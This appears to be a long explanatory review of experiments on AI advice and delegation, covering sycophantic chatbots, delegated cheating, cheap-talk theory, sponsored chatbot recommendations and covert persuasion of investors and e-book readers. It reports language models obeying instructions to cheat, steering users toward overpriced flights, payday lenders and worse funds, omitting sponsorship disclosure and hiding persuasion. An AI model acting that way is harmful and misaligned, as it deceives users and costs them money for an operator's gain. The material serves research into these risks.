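It also isn't certain that people with a real quarrel should have apologised. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, in which people's opinions could still change. Nobody heard the other side, so some participants may have been in the right, and the critical chatbot could have misled them.

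A more serious limitation is that the experiments lacked a control group that received no advice. They compared a chatbot that approved with one that disapproved, so the whole difference could have arisen because criticism made people more apologetic, while flattery had no effect. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval.

Conlon and Schwardmann raise this objection, and their own experiment included the missing control group. Chats with the ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, but chats with the chatbot instructed to be more agreeable narrowed the gap by only 0.03 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from zero.

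These results conflict less with those of Cheng and colleagues than they first appear to. In both, people stayed closer to their original view when the chatbot flattered them more. But the comparison with people who had no chat suggests that even a very agreeable chatbot left its users, on average, with roughly the views they would have held anyway. The same could be true of quarrels, though none of these experiments tested that.

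It could also be false, because someone in a quarrel who wants to hear that she isn't a bad friend has more pride at stake than someone who plans to keep $3 in a dictator game. Conlon and Schwardmann's 30 decisions included the dictator game, a public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma, but most of the others had nothing to do with other people's welfare.

Across all 30, the ordinary chatbot moved people who leaned toward the higher choice down by 0.11 standard deviations and those who leaned toward the lower one up by 0.10. If giving follows this pattern, a chatbot makes stingy people give slightly more and generous people slightly less, so the total hardly changes. That would fit the small differences in donations that Maier and colleagues found.

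Whether flattery spreads depends partly on whether people want it. According to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most participants who could choose preferred a sycophantic AI to more balanced ones for personal matters. They chose it because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, rather than for the quality of its advice. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were slightly less willing to use the extra-agreeable chatbot again than the ordinary one, possibly because the ordinary one already flattered them as much as they wanted.

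To test whether a warning helps, Ibrahim and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot, with or without a banner above the chat. One banner disclosed only that the chatbot was an AI, and it had no detectable effect. Another added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a third also mentioned harm to relationships and wellbeing.

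The two explicit warnings reduced trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust, but did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A small benefit is still possible, because the data are compatible with the explicit warnings reducing people's sense of being right by up to about 0.2 standard deviations. Before the study, the researchers had set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that mattered.

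### How other people punish selfishness after advice

In the experiment with GPT-J, people who had read advice held themselves mostly responsible for their reports. Other people might judge them more forgivingly, and someone who expects forgiveness has less reason to resist bad advice. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, by Margarita Leib, Nils Köbis and Ivan Soraperra, tested with real money whether others are more forgiving.

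The researchers first had 60 people choose between two options. One gave the chooser 100 points and a carbon-offset charity nothing, while the other gave the chooser 60 points and the charity 40. Each 100 points were worth £4, so the selfish option earned the chooser an extra £1.60. Before choosing, some people read advice from GPT-4 or a person to take one of the options, and others received no advice.

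Another 633 people, a representative US sample, then acted as evaluators. Each had 70 points and could spend up to 20 of them to punish the chooser, who lost three points for each one spent. Evaluators learned what the chooser had done, what the advice had recommended and whether a human or an AI had written it, but they didn't read the advice. Each evaluator made ten decisions, one for every combination, and the researchers carried out one decision for each of a randomly chosen tenth of the evaluators.

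The table shows how evaluators treated people who kept all 100 points. The last column converts the punishment into money.

| Advice the selfish person had received | Points an evaluator spent, out of 20 | Cost to the selfish person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.41 | 65p |
| To be selfish | 4.34 | 52p |
| To be generous | 6.12 | 73p |

Evaluators punished selfish people about a fifth less if they had followed selfish advice, and 13% more if they had ignored generous advice. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra had predicted both results from attribution theory, the psychological theory of how people explain each other's behaviour. Observers can attribute a selfish act partly to advice that encouraged it, but if the person ignored generous advice, they can attribute the act only to her character.

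After selfish advice, evaluators spent almost the same number of points on average whether an AI (4.33) or a person (4.35) had written it. The data rule out a difference much larger than a third of a point, so any undetected difference is far smaller than the effect of the advice itself.

Evaluators may partly have been rewarding obedience, since they punished generous people slightly more if those people had ignored selfish advice than if they had received no advice. But obedience can't be the whole explanation, because following advice instead of ignoring it reduced punishment by 1.8 points for selfish choices and only 0.5 for generous ones.

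The punishment was too mild to make selfishness unprofitable. Someone who received no advice and kept everything still had about 84 points on average, while someone who gave 40 to charity had about 54. The second figure includes a small loss because evaluators spent a little on punishing generous people too.

Evaluators also divided responsibility between the chooser and the advisor, on the same scale as in the GPT-J experiment, where a higher number puts more of it on the advisor. For people who had followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 with a human advisor and 35.7 with an AI, so those who followed the AI seemed slightly more responsible for their choices. But a two-point difference in an exploratory analysis is weak evidence, and the evaluators didn't act on this difference.

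Leib, Köbis and Soraperra suggest that the difference may have been too small for evaluators to spend money on. Evaluators could punish only the chooser, which may have drawn their attention away from the advisor. People who judged human and AI cases one after another may also have tried to be consistent, and an observer who sees only one case might react differently.

The first stage of this experiment can't show whether advice makes people selfish, although it looks like the missing test of selfish advice in a dictator game. The researchers needed the choosers' decisions only so that evaluators would have real people to punish. The 60 choosers were split into five groups of about 12, and in a group that small, a result of 50% could plausibly reflect a true share anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. The choosers also knew that strangers would see their decision and could take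 money from them.

### Letting a machine do the cheating

Someone who follows advice to cheat still has to do the cheating herself, which she can avoid by delegating the task to a machine. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied how people use this opportunity to delegate.

In the first study, 597 people did a task with ten die rolls, each paying one cent for a reported one, two cents for a two and so on. Some reported the numbers themselves, and the others had to have a machine report them. Of those using the machine, one group wrote rules stating which number it should report for each possible roll. Another picked one of three sets of example data to train it. A third group set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The researchers counted people as honest if their reports, rules or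 examples always matched the rolls, or if they turned the dial all the way to accuracy.

| Who reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine following the participant's rules | about 75% |
| A machine trained on data the participant picked | about 50% |
| A machine with a goal the participant set | about 15% |

In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever method they were offered, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

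Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of cheating, which includes having to see oneself as a cheat. People who write "if the roll is a two, report a six" know what they are asking for, whereas people who turn a dial toward profit can leave the method to the machine and tell themselves that they never asked it to lie.

Delegating to an AI may make people more willing to cheat than its advice does. Advice can supply a reason to cheat, but the person must still enter the false number, whereas someone who delegates can set a vague goal and leave that step to the AI. Vagueness doesn't explain the whole effect, because people who wrote explicit rules also cheated more than people who reported for themselves, which the researchers hadn't expected. Handing over the act may make cheating easier even when the instructions are clear.

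The 15% figure calls for some caution because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been counted as honest 14% of the time. Someone who left it in the middle may have wanted a compromise without thinking of it as a request to lie. The results held when the researchers changed the dial's labels and when they analysed the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories. Delegating with a vague goal therefore seems to increase cheating, but the size of the drop in honesty depends partly on which settings are counted as honest.

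People now mostly give AI systems instructions in ordinary language, which can be as precise as a rule or as vague as a dial setting. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for the die-rolling task, both for a human agent and for a machine. They described about a quarter of their instructions as requests for some cheating, a share similar to that found with explicit rules. Their requests to humans and to machines did not differ significantly.

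When the instructions called for cheating as much as possible, about half of the human agents refused, even though they would have earned more by complying, while the language models overwhelmingly obeyed. Explicitly prohibiting cheating in the specific task made the models comply less with instructions to cheat, but usually didn't stop them altogether. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all four and may behave differently.

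Delegation to an obedient machine can therefore remove two obstacles to cheating: the delegator's reluctance to do it herself and the chance that a human assistant refuses. Advice removes neither, because the person who receives it can still refuse. But none of these studies compared advice and delegation directly. Comparing these results with those of the GPT-J experiment doesn't help, because the two differed in stakes, participants and definition of cheating. A fair comparison would randomly assign people to decide alone, read advice to cheat or set a goal for a machine, all in the same task.

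Delegation can make people more selfish even when the agent is human, but it can also make them less selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports the less selfish effect in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. It also describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people delegated a version of the dictator game to other humans. They tended to choose the agents who would give away the least, and donations fell. The results may differ because a stingy agent can hurt its delegator in the first game but only saves her money in a dictator game.

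People who delegate to an AI may not face much blame for doing so. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* compared how people treated partners who had chosen to let a language model decide for them and partners whose decisions the model had taken over at random. People scored 0.53 on an index of prosocial behaviour in the first case and 0.55 in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also generally considered it appropriate to delegate openly. In this experiment, though, delegating did not mean asking a machine to cheat, and observers might be less forgiving if they could see that someone had set the machine to maximise profit.

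## What an AI advisor says when its interests differ from the user's

Someone who follows a chatbot's advice to cheat, or has a machine cheat for her, keeps the money. An advisor-serving choice instead costs her money and benefits the company behind the chatbot. Researchers can measure how often chatbots recommend such choices without human participants, by sending the chatbots requests from invented customers.

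### Where the bias comes from

Here, an AI advisor "has an interest" if its replies favour certain options and someone gains when users pick them. A language model can give biased advice without wanting anything. The bias can come from the operator's instructions, an advertiser's payment or tendencies the model acquired in training.

Operators usually give the model instructions in a system prompt, which the user normally never sees. If a travel site uses the prompt to tell the model to put certain airlines first, a model trained to follow instructions will tend to do so, and its advice will reflect the site's interest.

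An advertiser pays the operator rather than the model, so the payment changes the advice only if the operator acts on it, for instance by adding the advertiser's name to the system prompt. The operator may instead show an ad next to an unchanged answer. The terms of payment matter too. In *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), OpenAI introduced cost-per-click bidding, under which advertisers pay for each click. A click on an ad for a bad product can earn OpenAI as much as a click on an ad for a good one, at least until users learn to ignore the ads.

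AI models can become sycophantic without anyone ordering or paying for it. Developers train them partly on which replies people prefer, and people often like agreement, which is one likely cause. Flattery can still serve the operator if it brings users back. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, which explains why the company keeps ads out of its chatbot, argues that advertising would add to this incentive. A company that sells ads gains when people chat longer and return more often, although the most useful conversation might be short.

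Outsiders can also bias a chatbot. According to Swissinfo's *How AI chatbots can make you buy almost anything*, consumer organisations warn that companies could post fake reviews on sites such as Reddit, which chatbots may consult before recommending a product. The operator gains nothing from this, so it isn't a conflict of interest as defined earlier, but the user is no better off. Even an operator that refuses all advertising can pass on the fake reviews.

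### How a small bias blurs honest advice

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published what became the standard model of advice from someone whose interests differ from the listener's. They studied "cheap talk", meaning messages that don't themselves change the sender's payoff and that the listener can't check.

Suppose a bank's advisor knows what share of her savings a customer should put into a fund. Call this share θ. It is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the customer doesn't know it. She hears a message and then invests a share a. Because the bank earns fees, the advisor would like her to invest a bit more than is good for her, by a bias b. Each side wants to keep its own loss small:

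customer's loss = (a − θ)²

advisor's loss = (a − θ − b)²

The customer knows b, and the advisor knows that she knows it.

If b = 0.1 and the user believed whatever number she heard, an advisor who knew that the right share was 0.5 would say 0.6. She could expect this and subtract 0.1, but then the advisor would do better by saying 0.7. Whatever discount she applies, the advisor gains by exaggerating slightly more, so exact numbers stop carrying information.

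Vaguer messages can still be credible. Suppose the advisor says only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". The customer's best choice is the middle of the range she hears, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". If the advisor knows that the right share is exactly 0.3, it would like her to invest 0.4. That is 0.25 away from both choices, so it has no preference between the two messages. The advisor prefers 0.15 if the right share is lower than 0.3 and 0.65 if the share is higher. It therefore never gains by sending the wrong message, and the customer can believe what it says.

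The cutoff x is the share at which the advisor's preferred investment lies halfway between the customer's two responses:

x + b = ½ × [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½ − 2b

With more than two messages, the same condition makes each range 4b longer than the one below it. For b = 0.1, three ranges would have lengths of x, x + 0.4 and x + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 however small x is. The advisor can therefore use at most two messages, since three would require a bias below 1/12. Once the bias reaches 1/4, the advisor can't communicate anything.

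The two messages still help the customer, cutting her expected squared error from 0.083 without advice to 0.031. But her typical error is about 0.18 (the square root of 0.031), nearly twice the advisor's bias of 0.1. The advisor also does worse than it would under honesty. Its expected loss is 0.041, compared with 0.01 if it could commit to telling the truth and she believed it. A company whose chatbot has a small bias therefore has its own reason to want to be able to promise honesty credibly.

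This assumes that the customer knows the bias. A trusting customer who takes every number at face value invests 0.1 too much, or slightly less near the top of the scale. Her expected squared error is about 0.009, which is lower than the wary customer's, because the advisor still gives her precise information. Trust works well while the bias is small, but if the bias exceeds about a third, she does worse than someone who ignores the advice, and she cannot tell this from the messages. The wary customer never does worse than she would by ignoring the advice, because she disregards it once it becomes worthless.

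Chatbot users are probably closer to the trusting customer, since they often can't tell whether a bias exists, let alone how large it is. Chatbots also don't fully fit the advisor's role, because a language model that follows its prompt isn't necessarily working out which message pays best. But an operator could get much the same result by trying several prompts and keeping the most profitable one. Customers can check some claims, such as the price of a flight, so the safest ways for a biased advisor to mislead them are emphasis and omission.

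### Sponsored flights, maths help and payday loans

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how 23 language models handle conflicts of interest. They began with the philosopher Paul Grice's norms of conversation. A cooperative speaker says only what she has grounds to believe, gives as much information as the listener needs, stays relevant, and is brief and clear. An advertiser can profit from breaking each of these norms.

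US advertising rules include many of the same requirements. The Federal Trade Commission, the country's consumer protection agency, has acted against hidden fees, repeated prompts that wear people down, and rankings that look objective but depend on payment. Wu and colleagues used both sets of rules to derive seven scenarios in which one reply is better for the user and another is better for the company.

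In most of the tests, the model played an assistant on a flight-booking site. Wu and colleagues named three randomly chosen airlines as sponsors in its system prompt and asked it to favour them. An invented customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model received details of two flights. The sponsored one cost $1,200–1,500 and the other $500–699. Wu and colleagues call the sponsored flight "almost twice as expensive", but at these prices it cost between 1.7 and 3 times as much. The flights were otherwise so similar that the customer had little reason to choose the sponsored one.

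In the last two scenarios, the model was a general assistant instructed to promote certain sponsors when it believed this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Some users asked for help with a maths problem, and the sponsors were study services such as Chegg. Others were short of money, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer very expensive short-term loans.

The table shows how often four of the models gave the reply that favoured the company, averaged over types of user and, where both were tested, over answers with and without step-by-step reasoning. The three rows with an asterisk count only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight.

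| Reply that favours the company | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the sponsored flight | 83% | 50% | 37% | 28% |
| Brings up the sponsored flight when the user has asked to book the other one | 100% | 88% | 80% | 74% |
| Describes the sponsored flight more favourably* | 96% | 36% | 19% | 2% |
| Hides the price* | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Doesn't disclose the sponsorship* | 37% | 89% | 70% | 98% |
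| Promotes a study service as well as tackling the maths problem | 47% | 0% | 39% | 25% |
| Suggests a sponsored payday lender | at least 60% | 71% | at least 60% | 0–1% |

Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The experiment had no version without sponsors, so it doesn't show how often the models would have recommended that flight anyway. They would probably have done so rarely, because the customer had little to gain from paying twice as much.

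The paper's best-known figure for GPT-5.1, that it brought up sponsored options 94% of the time, is its rate with reasoning. This is also the least worrying kind of failure in the table. A customer who has already chosen a flight and hears about a dearer one can say no, and the interruption costs her a few seconds. (The paper is inconsistent about Claude 4.5 Opus here. The 74% comes from its detailed results, while its text gives 28% for poorer customers and 50% for richer ones.)

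A favourable description is harder for the customer to discount. The sponsors were chosen at random, so the sponsored flight should have been the better one at most half the time, even before considering its price. Grok 4.1 Fast still described it more favourably in almost every reply.

Wu and colleagues found no false statements by any model about prices, durations or stopovers. The models also rarely hid the price, except for weaker ones such as GPT-3.5, which hid it in about 92% of cases, and the newer Qwen 3 Next, which did so in 24%. They most often left out the sponsorship, omitting it in 65% of cases on average. The customer in the cheap-talk model needs this information to know that the advisor is biased.

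Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of the four models to recommend the sponsored flight and the most likely to omit the sponsorship. The prompt didn't ask any model to disclose or hide it, so the paper's word "concealment" may make a simple omission sound deliberate, though the effect on the customer is the same either way.

No model consistently put the user's interests first. GPT-5.1 never advertised a study service, but it suggested payday lenders to most people who were short of money. Claude 4.5 Opus promoted study services in a quarter of its replies but almost never suggested payday lenders. A company that tested its chatbot in only one of these situations could badly misjudge how it behaves in the others.

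These results are a poor guide to how models released since then would behave. Larger and newer models were better for the customer in the Claude and Gemini families, slightly better in the GPT family, and worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

### Reasoning and the customer's apparent wealth

The message containing the request also described the customer. Some customers were neurosurgeons, senior lawyers or technology executives, and others worked in warehouses or fast food. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of the richer customers and 49% of the poorer ones. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from 8% for poorer customers to 65% for richer ones, while Claude 4.5 Opus's rate was almost the same for both groups.

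Reasoning before answering made the models treat richer and poorer customers more differently. It raised the rate at which they recommended the sponsored flight to richer customers by 17.5 percentage points, give or take 10. For poorer customers the rate fell by 9 points, though this drop wasn't statistically significant across all the models. For some models, reasoning affected the rate more than the customer's wealth did. Claude 4.5 Opus never recommended the sponsored flight when it used extended thinking, so its overall average of 28% implies a rate of around 56% without it.

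But the customers also differed in why they were travelling. The richer ones wanted to go to a concert, visit friends or take a holiday, while the poorer ones had to deal with an urgent problem, such as a relative whose care had fallen through. A model might recommend the cheaper flight because the customer is in trouble, whatever she earns.

A follow-up test avoids some of this confusion by giving the model exact figures. Wu and colleagues stated how much money the customer had, from $400 to $200,000, and what commission the site would earn on the sponsored ticket: 1%, 10% or 20%. They then fitted this equation to each model's recommendations:

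log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) / customer's wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored price

Here α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight. A high β means the model recommends it less often when the extra cost is a larger share of the customer's wealth, and a high γ means it does so more often when the company earns more. An extra $750 is over a third of a customer's wealth if they have $2,000, but less than half a percent if they have $200,000.

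Most models responded to the customer's wealth, so the difference between surgeons and warehouse workers probably wasn't only due to the reasons for their trips. The commission had a weaker and less consistent effect. After the researchers put the two on a comparable scale, β was 2.57 and γ was 0.01 for Gemini 3 Pro. The model hardly responded to the commission, even though it ranged from $13.50 to $270 on a $1,350 ticket.

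This is some evidence against the idea that the models were acting to make money for the site. An advisor doing that should promote a flight more strongly when selling it brings in 20 times as much. The models seem instead to have responded to the request to favour certain airlines and weighed it against what the customer could afford. But several of them recommended the sponsored flight almost every time, so a higher commission could hardly have made them recommend it more often.

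Some recommendations served neither side's interests. When the customer could afford only the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the expensive one 21% of the time on average. When she couldn't afford either, the rate rose to 32%.

### Whether the models were just following orders

The prompt told the models to favour the sponsors, so one could object that the experiment measures obedience to the operator rather than whose interests the models put first.

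Wu and colleagues reply that they deliberately phrased the instruction as a suggestion. One version asked the model to "prioritize displaying" the sponsors' flights, another asked it to try to guide customers toward them, and the third mentioned company guidelines that recommended favouring them. The wording made no significant difference. A model could follow any of these versions and still recommend the cheaper flight to someone who would gain nothing from the sponsored one. Still, the second version is close to an order to sell the sponsored flights, and a human employee would understand it that way.

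The maths problems are stronger evidence because the instruction there put the user first. Every model tried to solve the problem itself every time, and Wu and colleagues note that many models can solve such problems almost perfectly, so users would seldom have needed a study service. Models that often promoted one anyway went beyond what the operator had asked for. The payday loans are less clear-cut. Someone who can't afford her brother's insulin might conceivably be better off with an expensive loan than with none. But in another case a person has just gambled away his life savings, and it is hard to see how a loan could benefit him.

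Wu and colleagues also added an instruction to act only in the customer's best interests. Most models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, although many still recommended it sometimes. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often in nearly every condition, frequently more than 90% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended thinking recommended it much less, even when the added instruction was to act only for the booking site. Neither pattern looks like the models were following the instructions. One possible explanation is that any mention of competing interests strengthened a tendency the models already had from training, but the experiment didn't test this.

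The objection is only partly right. Every prompt in the tests included a request to promote something, so the tests don't show that a model would favour a company over its user without such a request. They do show that the same request has very different effects depending on the model, and that an operator can't always undo those effects by adding a line about the customer's interests. According to the objection, the operator is responsible. Wu and colleagues agree that websites should answer for their chatbots, but say the companies that make the models should too.

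### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic promise

OpenAI began showing ads to some American ChatGPT users on 9 February 2026. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company promises that answers depend only on what is "most helpful to you". The system picks ads based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and earlier reactions to ads. Advertisers don't see the chats. OpenAI keeps ads away from sensitive topics such as health and politics, and from users it believes are under 18.

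The ads appear only in the free version and in Go, the cheapest subscription. Free users can turn them off if they accept fewer messages a day. The users who pay the least are therefore the most exposed to ads. Wu and colleagues raise this against the argument that ads make AI more accessible, since a free assistant is worth less if it serves its users less well.

OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that ads appear below the answer and that the system selects them by "expected relevance and outcomes". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) says this selection runs separately from the system that writes the replies, so that a fault in one doesn't delay the other. A language model reads the conversation and suggests possible ads. The ad system therefore receives information from the chat, but OpenAI promises that no information flows back.

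If that is how it works, the flight experiment is weak evidence about ordinary ChatGPT answers, because the model that gave the advice had the sponsors in its prompt. The experiment more closely resembles OpenAI's Sponsored Agents, the chatbots that businesses pay for, and the assistants that shops and travel sites run themselves.

Francesco Salvi, a researcher on the e-book experiment, told Swissinfo that trusting the promise would require a structural separation between ads and answers, as well as outside auditors. The design EconoTimes described would meet only the first condition. OpenAI also has a lot of money at stake. It reported that its ads were generating revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August 2026.

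Google already shows ads in AI Mode, the version of its search engine that answers in conversation. Sood (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* that the company extended them to ten more countries in October, including India and Canada, and promised to label them clearly. In the United States, sponsored results can now also appear when a user asks a follow-up question.

Google may also put ads in its chatbot, Gemini. Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, found that Google DeepMind was looking for an engineering director to develop ads for the Gemini app. The listing describes using several messages from a chat to choose ads that suit the user. This suggests that Google is planning such ads, but it doesn't establish a policy or show whether the ads would stay separate from Gemini's answers.

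Anthropic took the opposite position in February 2026. It wants Claude to act "unambiguously in our users' interests", and has ruled out sponsored links beside conversations, answers that advertisers can influence, and product placements users didn't ask for. The company earns money from subscriptions and business contracts.

To explain the decision, Anthropic gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress or habits, while one with ads would have a reason to look for something to sell. OpenAI's ban on ads near health topics might cover this case. But Anthropic objects even to ads kept separate from the answers, because they create an incentive to keep people chatting, and it argues that advertising tends to spread once a company's revenue targets depend on it.

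That argument could apply to Anthropic too if it ever needed the revenue. The company leaves open the possibility of accepting ads, and promises only to be transparent about its reasons if it does. Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* reports that Anthropic still rejects ads, but suggests that its stock market listing and large financial commitments could test that policy.

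Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges apply to the companies' own chatbots. A travel site that builds an assistant on one of their models writes its own system prompt and can name any airlines it wants there.

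## How users choose when a chatbot promotes someone else's interest

A chatbot that recommends an overpriced flight harms the customer only if she books it. The experiment with two index funds shows how often people follow such advice when their earnings depend on the choice.

### Two funds, one of them always worse

In April and May 2026, Greubel and colleagues had 2,300 people act as investors. Each got 100 units of play money in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1. They chose once how much to put into an index fund every period, from 15 to 100 units, and the rest went into an account that paid no interest. In each period, the index had a 70% chance of rising 30% and a 30% chance of falling 10%.

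Only after fixing the amount did investors see the two funds. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and took 9% of the final balance, while fund B charged 6 units and took 3%. Both tracked the same index, so growth multiplied both balances by the same factor and only the fees mattered. For someone who invested 100 units per period, this is what the fees left of each contribution, before growth:

Fund A: (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.18

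Fund B: (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.18

Fund B therefore paid about 2% more, whatever the index did. The fixed charge took a larger share of small investments, so someone who invested 45 units kept 39.13 with A and 37.83 with B. The funds broke even at 66.7 units, with A better below that amount and B better above it. For every investor, one fund was worse however the index performed, but identifying it took some arithmetic.

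Some investors chose without advice. Others first chatted with GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had instructed to "subtly steer" them toward a randomly chosen fund and never to admit doing so. When the researchers asked the same model neutrally, it identified the better fund in 99% of 1,000 test cases, so its bad recommendations came from the instruction rather than poor arithmetic.

The remaining investors chatted with a person, either another participant or someone who reported working as a financial advisor. These advisors earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they had to promote. Like the investors who used the bank's chatbot, these investors knew that a bonus depended on their choice, but nobody told them which fund triggered it.

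Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows the share who did so after a chat.

| Advisor | When the advisor promoted the better fund | When the advisor promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial professional | 82.2% | 38.4% |

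When the neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of people who chose well fell by 29 percentage points, which is almost half of those who would otherwise have chosen well. When it promoted the better fund, about two thirds of those who would otherwise have chosen badly chose well, a larger effect relative to the room for change.

The bank's chatbot influenced investors more than other participants did, by 10 points when promoting the better fund and 14 when promoting the worse one. Its advantage over people who sell investments for a living is less certain. Only 200 investors chatted with one of these professionals, and when the advice was bad, the result did not differ significantly from that of the two chatbots combined. The professionals may be roughly as persuasive as GPT-5 mini, but a bank can have a chatbot talk to all its customers at once for very little money.

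It isn't clear why the chatbot beat the human advisors. Most investors sent their advisor only one message, and both kinds of advisor mostly talked about fees. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate the transcripts for persuasiveness without knowing who the advisor was. It gave the AI's advice 6.2 out of 9 on average and the humans' 4.7, and these ratings statistically account for much of the chatbot's advantage. But they don't show what made the AI's advice more persuasive, and the judge was the same model that had written that advice, though Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar ratings. Investors may also have trusted the advice more because it came from an AI.

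The researchers ran the groups on different days instead of assigning people to them at random, which weakens the comparison with unadvised investors. The groups differed somewhat in age and region of origin, but adjusting for such differences hardly changed the results. The direction of the advice was random within each group, so the 53-point gap between the neutral chatbot's two columns doesn't depend on this comparison.

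The stakes were also tiny. Investing one unit per period in the index produced an average total of about 11 units over the six periods. An investor who put in 100 units per period and picked the worse fund therefore lost about 22 units, or less than 6p. The most anyone could expect to lose by choosing badly was about 9p. Few people would check a chatbot's calculations to save that amount, but someone choosing a pension might be more careful.

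### Whether financial knowledge protects people

Among investors who put in 67 units or more, 88% chose the better fund on their own, but only 48% did when a chatbot promoted the worse one. University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), a press release about the experiment, presents this as evidence that AI can mislead even financially capable people. These investors did score higher on financial literacy, on average, than those who invested less.

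However, the bigger investors' good choices may owe less to skill than it seems. Among people who had no advice, 88% of those who invested more than 66 units picked Fund B, which was the right choice for them. But 72% of those who invested less or exactly 66 units also picked B, even though it was the wrong choice for them. Most unadvised investors apparently preferred B whatever they had invested. Greubel and colleagues suggest that this is because people often compare funds by their percentage fee, and B's was lower. If so, many of the bigger investors were right by luck, and the chatbot talked them out of a rule of thumb rather than a considered judgement.

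Literacy seems to have helped a little. Among investors whom a chatbot steered toward the worse fund, the chance of choosing the better fund was 5 percentage points higher for each more correct answer on a four-question literacy test. This is only a correlation, though it holds after adjusting for education, age and other traits.

The smaller investors had the most to gain from good advice. Only 28% of them chose the better fund on their own, compared with 74% after the neutral chatbot promoted it and 86% after the bank's chatbot did. A warning that made them distrust all chatbots would have done them more harm than good.

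### Sponsored e-books

Shopping experiments mostly test whether a chatbot can steer people toward a particular product. An early one, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), showed that a GPT-4 assistant could do this while appearing to ask about the customer's preferences.

Salvi and colleagues tested five leading models from early 2026 with 2,012 regular e-book readers, in a much more realistic shop of 5,495 real e-books. The table shows the percentage of participants who chose a sponsored book, against the baseline of 20%, and a detection score. Participants who noticed any bias named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those books that were really sponsored. Those who noticed none scored zero.

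| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

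Instructing the chatbot to persuade users made a significant difference, and it worked about equally well with all five models. Replacing the search page with a chatbot without that instruction made no significant difference.

Hiding the persuasion halved the chatbot's influence, measured from the 20% baseline. A shop that wants to steer customers therefore has to weigh sales against the risk of being caught, although that risk was low either way. Only 22% of participants noticed any bias when the chatbot persuaded openly, and 15% when it hid its aim. Those who noticed could usually name the books it favored.

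The chatbots praised almost every sponsored book, and wrote 67 more words about it on average than about the others. But the tactics most closely linked to readers choosing the sponsored book made the other books look worse, either by adding caveats or by describing them flatly. The chatbots rarely made up claims outright. The link between tactics and readers' choices is only a correlation, because the models adapted their tactics to each reader, and some readers may have been easier to persuade whatever the chatbot wrote.

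### Whether the steered reader is any worse off

A reader who picks a sponsored novel may enjoy it just as much. Salvi and colleagues tried to measure this by letting participants give up their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. They conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction.

That reading is generous. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet about two thirds of participants in every group preferred $1 to their book. The test shows that steered readers valued their choice no less than other readers did, but most participants can't have valued theirs much.

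The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it now took the dollar. The share barely changed among people who had used the search page. The warning and labels made no difference to this drop, so people who had seen "Sponsored" next to a book still seem to have learned something from the explanation afterwards. They may have realised that the book didn't suit them, or just resented the manipulation.

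The objection is fair for e-books, because readers who were steered lost at most a book closer to their taste. It doesn't hold for the funds, where the chatbot moved people toward an option that left all of them with less money. How much harm real shops do depends on whether the companies that pay for promotion sell worse or more expensive products than their rivals.

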